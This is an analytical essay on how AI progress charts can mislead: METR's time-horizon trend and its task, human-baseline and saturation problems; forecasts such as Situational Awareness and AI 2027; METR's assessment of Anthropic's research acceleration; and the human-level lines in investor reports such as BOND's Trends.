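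*How to game the METR plot*, a post by the LessWrong user shash42, points out that only about 14 tasks determined the results in the range of a few hours. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, so a company that wanted a higher point on the chart could train its model on similar ones. The post shows that this would be easy, but not that anyone has done it. Companies also have good commercial reasons to train models in both subjects, and any improvement that results from such training is real.

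METR's main defence is that the slope matters more than the level. If models' time horizons were always, say, five times shorter on realistic tasks, every point would be too high by the same distance on the log scale, and the doubling time would still be right. This works only if the gap stays constant. If training on checkable tasks improves models much faster on those tasks than on others, the slope will exaggerate progress on ordinary work. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't show whether the gap is constant, because they would all share the bias.

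### Who were the human testers?

The people METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are not typical workers, but Kwa acknowledges that they are slower than the best engineers at AI companies. METR usually has only about four attempts per task, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, it relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

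*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. METR treats each time as exact, so the re-analysis added the uncertainty from having few attempts, failed attempts and estimated times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts took. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than the intended experts, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

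The chart has a log scale, so multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, so is every horizon, and the line sits 1.2 doublings too high. At one doubling every seven months, the models would reach each level about eight months later than the chart indicates.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the horizon rises from two hours to eight in six months, doubling every three months. If the two-hour tasks have the right human times but the eight-hour tasks really take people four hours, the horizon doubled only once in those six months. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem because most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human times. METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check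 a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers.

The objection about human testers is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours and a weaker reason to distrust the trend since 2019. It is a serious problem for claims that progress sped up in the last year.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to tasks in other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

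A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models' computer use would lag their software work by three to four years. Someone who uses the software chart to predict when models can do on-screen office work could therefore be years too early, even if the trend there is just as steep.

In some fields, the length of a task hardly predicts whether a model can do it, so a time horizon isn't very meaningful there. METR found this with questions about videos. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict success either, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

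This affects how suddenly AI might take over a kind of work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's work as evidence of "rapid surges", in which models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. If later models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's, their success rate on tasks of any given length will rise from 20% to 80% in about five doublings of the horizon, or just under three years at seven months each. But Nguyen and Fithian note that other researchers, who had workers evaluate AI on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success. Where that is true, success rates on long and short tasks rise together, and a small gain in ability can move the 50% point a long way.

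*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It concludes that a time horizon is a useful summary of one benchmark rather than a fixed property of a model. METR takes a similar view and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "the time horizon of GPT-5" means its horizon on METR's tasks.

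### Too few long tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so the chart had a saturation problem too. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less. According to METR (2026), Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise.

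*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test set has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those tasks take humans.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include both almost no progress and a very large gain. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the horizon barely grew, whereas 66 hours would be a thirteenfold increase. The uncertainty about the gain is smaller than this range suggests, because errors partly cancel when comparing two models, but a chart with only the points shows none of it.

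The method of analysis also matters more at this end of the chart. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that model was the last point on the chart in that form. METR was running out of tasks, but a reader who saw the points end there might have suspected a plateau.

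Kwa replies that the chart was always meant to show the long-run slope, and that the horizon of any one model matters much less. The numbers for Opus 4.6 support this. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of about 4 minutes, so reaching 12 hours with Opus 4.6 35 months later took 7.5 doublings, at 4.7 months each. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 hours instead, the doubling time is 5.5 months, and if it is 66 hours, the doubling time is 3.5 months. The trend is much less uncertain than the model's horizon, which has a twelvefold range, because the horizon had grown so much since GPT-4.

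### Equal steps that are not equally hard

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by re-analysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula, where t is the human time, with a flexible curve that can rise at varying rates but never falls. All the models share this curve, so it shows how human time translates into difficulty for AI in general.

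The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. A model that completes half of the 3-minute tasks is therefore close to completing half of the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much bigger improvement, although both steps are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a log scale.

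To check that the flexible curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted the results on the rest. The curve did better than a method close to METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the difference was too small to be certain.

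Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in their re-analysis. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and rescaled the results to fit METR's axis. The points landed almost exactly on METR's. METR's straight-line assumption seems to smooth over the flat stretch, so the chart may represent ability well even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

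The finding is more worrying for the chart's future, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks or months. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, horizons will rise sharply as models pass through that range, even if the models keep improving at the same pace. If difficulty rises steeply instead, progress will appear to slow.

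Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that its human completion times are sound, so their results don't answer Witkin's objections.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

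Two news reports of the update, Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. But the paper's main result was a doubling about every seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. It mentioned a faster pace only as a possibility for 2024, which METR later put at four months. Readers who start from four months will see almost no change in the new figure, even though it is nearly twice the pace of the paper's main result.

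Estimates of the doubling time over short periods vary a lot. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024, which is six months rather than four.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR | 2024 | Possibly 4 months | 8 times |
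| Greenblatt | 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Faisal, citing The Information | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The evidence that progress has sped up since 2024 is fairly strong, because several estimates show a speedup and the newest one uses longer tasks. The pace is much less certain. Faisal notes that the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates, so the problem Cunningham raised has become more important. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon in February also already included a 40-hour week. Forecasts in essays that extend the trend line into the 2030s depend heavily on which of these doubling times they use.

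METR's open-ended tasks are an attempt to address the complaint that its tasks are too tidy. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving on these tasks as well. On designing evaluations, METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, though. It is also unclear how the newer grade fits with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using.

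The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI had reported a similar gap that week between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees give its models. These results fit the suspicion that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, but METR has too few judgment tasks to tell whether the gap is growing. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

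## Start dates and projected lines in forecasting essays

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) in two years. That factor is about 11 for a doubling time of 7 months, 64 for 4 months, and about 100 for 3.6 months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, these rates give horizons of about 3, 19 and 30 working weeks after two years. Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, a difference of 12 days, raises the result by more than half. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, which in turn depends on where the trend line starts.

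### How the first date sets the slope

To get a doubling time from two points, divide the months between them by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the newsletter Understanding AI gives rounded time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had half its horizon. Here are four lines that all end at Opus 4.6:

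| First model on the line | Months covered | Doubling time | Doubling time if Opus 4.6 is really at 5.3 or 66 hours | Projected horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 4.7 months | 5.5 or 3.5 months | 420 hours |
| o1 | 14 | 3.4 months | 4.7 or 2.1 months | 1,700 hours |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 3.0 months | 7.3 or 1.3 months | 3,100 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2.0 months | No growth, or 0.6 months | 49,000 hours |

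At 2,000 working hours a year, the first line projects a task length of about ten weeks and the last projects almost 25 years. The last line uses only two months of data, and hardly anyone would project two years ahead from that. But the other three start dates are defensible, since each marks a well-known model, and their projections still differ by a factor of seven.

The fourth column shows the slopes recalculated at the confidence limits for Opus 4.6. The three-year slope changes far less than the six-month one, which is the main advantage of a long window. Fitting a line to every model in the window, instead of joining two points, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

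The argument for a recent start date is that the process behind the trend may have changed, in which case older points describe a process that no longer exists. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI, apparently from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing the start date after looking at the data is also risky. Someone who tries ten start dates and keeps the steepest line is reporting selectively, like a company that shows only its best five benchmarks out of twenty.

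A speed-up can be hard to see even on a log scale. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies looks close to a straight line on a log chart, yet it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. If one company earns 90 and triples every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. A long-run average would hide the rise in total growth, and a forecaster with only the latest year's data might think every company had sped up.

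Readers should see both lines, because the gap between them shows how much the forecast depends on which one is used. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* is a good example. It plots one line with the old doubling time of seven months, one with a newer doubling time of 3.5 months, and a third on which progress returns to the slower pace by the end of 2026.

### "Situational Awareness"

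Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains one of the best-known projected lines. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

The chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" shows effective compute on a log scale. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power for the same performance raises effective compute tenfold. Labels on the chart compare GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The line then continues to the end of 2027.

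The training compute figures are the most certain part. Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The algorithmic gains are less certain. His best data came from image recognition, where efficiency roughly tripled every year from 2012 to 2021. AI companies no longer published such figures for language models, so he used prices and public research to infer a gain of 10 to 100 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In the caption, he notes that the chart contains "rough estimates".

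The start date also affects the growth rate of training compute, which is a factor of 7 to 10 a year measured from GPT-2 in 2019, but 3 to 5 measured from GPT-3 in 2020. Aschenbrenner called the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 unusual and took the longer-run rate of about 3 a year as his guide, rather than the steeper one. Combined with the algorithmic trend, that rate would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in four years. His best guess was 100,000, partly because he expected companies to build enormous data centres.

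The labels are much weaker than the compute estimates. Aschenbrenner based them on what had impressed people about each model, and one of his GPT-2 examples was the best of ten tries. For GPT-4 he also had exam results. He called the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", but on the chart the labels work like a second axis that measures ability. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* separates his claim that effective compute can grow by another five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from his claim that ability will grow comparably, which could be false even if the first is true.

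Another way of converting compute into ability shows how uncertain the conversion is. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At that rate, five more orders of magnitude would add 3.3 to 5 standard deviations. A model that started at the human median would then match the best person in about 2,300 at the low end of that range, or the best in 3.5 million at the high end. Redwood Research attaches "big error bars" to its estimate.

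Aschenbrenner's main forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is not yet settled. He correctly expected agents to replace chatbots, and models to think for much longer before answering. The first reasoning models came out later in 2024, and by November 2026 agents could do some software tasks that take a person a week, but they had not replaced AI researchers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR about signs that this might change soon.

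These successes are weak evidence for the line on the chart, because Aschenbrenner discussed agents and longer thinking under "unhobbling", which the chart leaves out. He used the term to mean removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities. He also wrote that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data, but neither caveat appears on the chart.

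### AI 2027 and its bending curve

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecast relied heavily on extending METR's time horizons along a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Such a curve bends upward on a log scale.

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last:

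| Doublings completed | Steady six-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 16 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |

Suppose one curve doubles every six months, while another's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After three doublings, the curves are less than two months apart, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. After twenty, they are more than five years apart. The second curve's doubling times never total more than 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1), so it reaches tasks of infinite length after five years.

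Cotra gives a reasonable argument for some upward bend, which is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can hardly share the job of fixing one bug, but they can split up a month of software work. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by handing out the pieces and keeping good records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

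The best-known criticism of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. It argues that the curve had neither a good theoretical justification nor much support from past data. The AI Futures Project released an improved model that June, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, adds that its author had tried the simulation earlier and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

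Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked a draft of the critique for errors. He replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. That is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't make the date it predicts more reliable. titotal is right that the data were not enough to show that this curve was the correct one, nor did they establish that the line would stay straight, so rejecting the bend doesn't justify confidence in a later date.

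The forecasters later conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that disagreement over the bend could lead to "vastly different predictions". They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

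The new method is still sensitive to its starting point and slope. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and the target at 20, so the uplift minus 1 has to double 4.2 times, from 1 to 19. If each doubling takes five months, as he estimates, AI reaches the target in about May 2028. If each takes 3.6 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, AI reaches it in late 2027. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, AI would reach the target in 2030 with five-month doublings.

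Kokotajlo's forecasts moved a long way, first later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates, the dates he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for an "intelligence explosion" was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. In August 2025, his median for artificial general intelligence was the end of 2029, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. In August 2026, they judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

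### Forecasts that were too low

Cautious forecasters have also been badly wrong. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best models scored about 5% in 2021. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, above the top of their range.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. She calculated that the trend since 2019 would produce a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours, then raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours.

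Her forecast also depended mostly on the slope. Starting from five hours, 13 months of growth gives 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 48 hours if it is four. Her median was therefore close to the old trend, and the top of her range was below what four-month doublings would give.

By March, she thought her forecast was much too low. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. To get there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double every 3.5 months.

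METR's November update suggests that her January median was too low. News reports attribute a "working week" to the best models, and if that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is well below her March guess. METR used a new set of tasks, however, so neither comparison is exact. Starting with the long trend and adjusting it a little was a sensible method in January, but it works poorly when the trend has recently changed.

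### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published a comparison of Anthropic's progress in two periods. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or 3, both outside the confidence interval.

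When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too big. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

Even the baseline period varies between accounts. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the past year with only the previous twelve months. If progress was steady before October 2025, these descriptions agree. If it had already sped up in 2024, a baseline that starts earlier makes the latest year look more exceptional.

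It also matters whether the slope changed or there was a single jump. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 10 points at once. Progress that year is twice as fast as before, but the following year it is back to 10 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results of Anthropic's public models alone. He argues that this explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

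Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that the evidence could help other AI developers. The redacted evidence may strengthen METR's case, and Mowshowitz thinks it does. But METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine them.

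In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, and that seems right. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, saw far more than any outsider, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The finding is good evidence that Anthropic had sped up on tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence for any exact ratio or for how long the faster pace will last.

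Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than that. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each provided half of the old growth and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to triple for the total to double. Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, though people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

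Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, the forecasters behind AI 2027, also revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). On November 10, they calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

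This brought the forecast back to the year in the original scenario, but it doesn't show that the original curve was right, because the new dates come mainly from METR's evidence about one company. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that small changes in the acceleration can move the dates a lot.

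The estimated speed-up depends heavily on which of METR's own ratios is used. The forecasters' figure of 1.7 is roughly what one gets by attributing to AI 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. If the true ratio is 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have been surprising.

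## Human-level lines and growth curves in investor reports

While forecasters extend a trend line into the future, investors more often add a horizontal line for human performance and show that AI has crossed it, or is about to. They also tend to put such charts next to charts of users, revenue and prices. A prominent example is *Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), a 340-page slide deck on AI from the venture capital firm BOND. Mary Meeker became known for her earlier reports on the internet, and The AI Economy's *10 Charts That Define the AI Boom, According to Mary Meeker* counts her reports among the most closely watched in the industry.

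### What BOND counts as performance

BOND uses the word "performance" for very different measurements. All of these charts have it in their titles:

| What the chart plots | Source and dates | Claim in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Best MMLU accuracy of each year | Stanford HAI, 2019–2024 | AI surpassed human accuracy and realism in 2024 |
| How often testers took an AI for a human | Jones and Bergen, March 2025 | 73% and rising |
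| Visits to the website of ElevenLabs, a voice generator | Similarweb, 2023–2025 | AI audio is increasingly realistic |
| Computing power used in training, with an index of IT prices | Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve, 1989–2024 | Prices fall and performance rises |
| Chatbot Arena score of each month's top model | Stanford HAI, January 2024 to February 2025 | Models are converging rapidly |
| Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems, open and closed models | Epoch AI, June 2023 to April 2025 | The gap is closing |
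| Four benchmarks, with one model per company | Artificial Analysis, January 2025 | The gap is closing |

BOND took the MMLU chart from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The human line is at 89.8%, which BOND calls the "generally-accepted benchmark for human performance" in a note. BOND also explains there what MMLU tests, but doesn't mention in the note or the title that the benchmark was saturated. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a summary of the chapter BOND drew on, mentions the saturation and lists harder tests. The best systems scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 2% on FrontierMath, and 35.5% on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, compared with 97% for people on BigCodeBench. A slide about BigCodeBench would have been just as accurate as one about MMLU, and would have shown AI at little more than a third of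 the human level.

The 73% comes from a version of the Turing test. About 500 people talked to both a human and an AI and had to decide which was which. Someone who can't tell them apart will pick the AI as the human half the time, so the human line is 50%. The testers picked the AI 73% of the time, which means they found it more convincing than the real person. The AI Economy adds that GPT-4.5 got this result when it adopted a persona, a condition missing from BOND's title and note. BOND kept another caveat, that most of the conversations were about feelings and everyday topics rather than facts.

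The ElevenLabs chart measures website visitors, not performance. Advertising or a free trial can bring in more visitors whether or not the company's voices sound more human. Training compute is a better proxy for performance. BOND notes that the two are usually closely correlated, though compute is not a direct measure.

The two charts about the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones don't fully support their titles. On the hardest MATH problems, DeepSeek's open R1 scored 93% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95%. Both scores are so close to 100% that the small gap may only reflect saturation. The chart of four benchmarks covers a single month, so it can't show a gap closing. It also compares OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with non-reasoning models from Anthropic and Meta, and its note doesn't specify which DeepSeek model was used. Stanford HAI had described two of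 the four benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval, as saturated.

For 2030 and 2035, BOND printed ChatGPT's own lists of ten things that AI will probably do.

### Users, prices and tokens

Most of the deck is about business. Readers can easily mistake its adoption charts for charts of ability, and can easily misread what they show about adoption too. BOND compares the internet with the ChatGPT app and finds that the share of users outside North America reached 90% in year 23 for the internet and in year 3 for the app. The AI Economy reported this as ChatGPT having "achieved 90 percent adoption in just three years". But the 90% describes where users live, so an app with only ten users would reach it if nine of them lived outside North America. The internet also took decades to spread because people needed cables and computers first, while ChatGPT, as BOND points out, launched when much of the world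 was already online.

BOND also reports that the price of using AI models fell by 99.7% in two years, a figure that also comes from the AI Index. According to Fortune (2025), the price of using a system that performs at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A 280-fold drop is 99.6%, so this is almost certainly the same result. BOND's title and commentary don't mention the fixed level of performance, so a reader may conclude that the best models became 99.7% cheaper. But Stanford HAI noted that o1 cost nearly six times as much as GPT-4o. If the performance level is stated, the price chart is arguably a better measure of progress than several of the performance charts, because it shows how much less people pay for the same ability.

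Another slide shows Google processing 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. Some of that growth surely came from higher demand. But models that reason before answering produce many more tokens per question, and the total covers all of Google's products, including any AI features that people didn't ask for.

### Where a human line comes from

Anyone drawing a human line has to decide which people to test, how much time and help they get, and whether to use their average or their best score. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU gives two very different figures. Untrained workers recruited online got 34.5% of the questions right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The other figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts and is the one BOND used. It is based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile for exams where that data was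 available, and on educated guesses for the rest.

The 89.8% figure is the estimated score of an imaginary panel, with a top medical student answering the medical questions, a top law graduate answering the legal ones, and so on through 57 subjects. A model that beats it knows more across all those fields than any one person does, but may still know less about medicine than a good doctor.

AI passed the human level set by crowd workers in 2020, when the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, but took at least three more years to pass the level set by experts. DailyAI, reporting on an earlier AI Index, says Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass the experts' level, with a score of 90.04%. It did so in December 2023, and only with Google's voting method, whereas BOND's title puts the crossing in 2024.

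Gemini's lead over the experts was 0.24 points, less than the standard error of a score on MMLU, and the expert estimate is uncertain by far more than that. If the estimate had been four points lower, GPT-4 would have crossed the line in March 2023 with a score of 86.4%. Readers would learn much more from a chart with a shaded band from 34.5% to 89.8%, with the group at each end labeled, than from a single line called "human".

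### Charts that rescale every benchmark

Some charts put many benchmarks on one axis by expressing each score as a percentage of human performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this for 11 benchmarks, from image recognition to software engineering. The calculation is simple: divide the best model's score by the human baseline and multiply by 100. These examples apply it to MMLU and to OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can do tasks on a computer:

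| Result | Raw score | Human baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on MMLU, against experts | 86.4% | 89.8% | 96% |
| GPT-4 on MMLU, against crowd workers | 86.4% | 34.5% | 250% |
| Random guessing on MMLU, against experts | 25% | 89.8% | 28% |
| Best agent on OSWorld | 66.3% | About 72% | 92% |

The OSWorld agent fails a third of its tasks but scores 92% of human level, because people fail more than a quarter of them. On MMLU, random guessing scores more than a quarter of expert level. A perfect score is 111% on MMLU and about 139% on OSWorld, so a line that levels off at 108% may only reflect saturation. Near the top, differences in reliability are almost invisible on this scale. If people score 98% and a model scores 96%, the model is at 98% of human performance but makes twice as many mistakes.

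Readers can also easily mistake the unit. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100% in 2025". These are percentages of the human baseline, but quoted alone, the sentence suggests that AI solved nearly every task. The report's timeline gives raw scores of about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these scores to be close to human level, the baseline must be somewhere near 80%. But the tasks come from real software problems that programmers solved, so one could also defend a baseline of 100%, which would put the models at about 77% of the human baseline.

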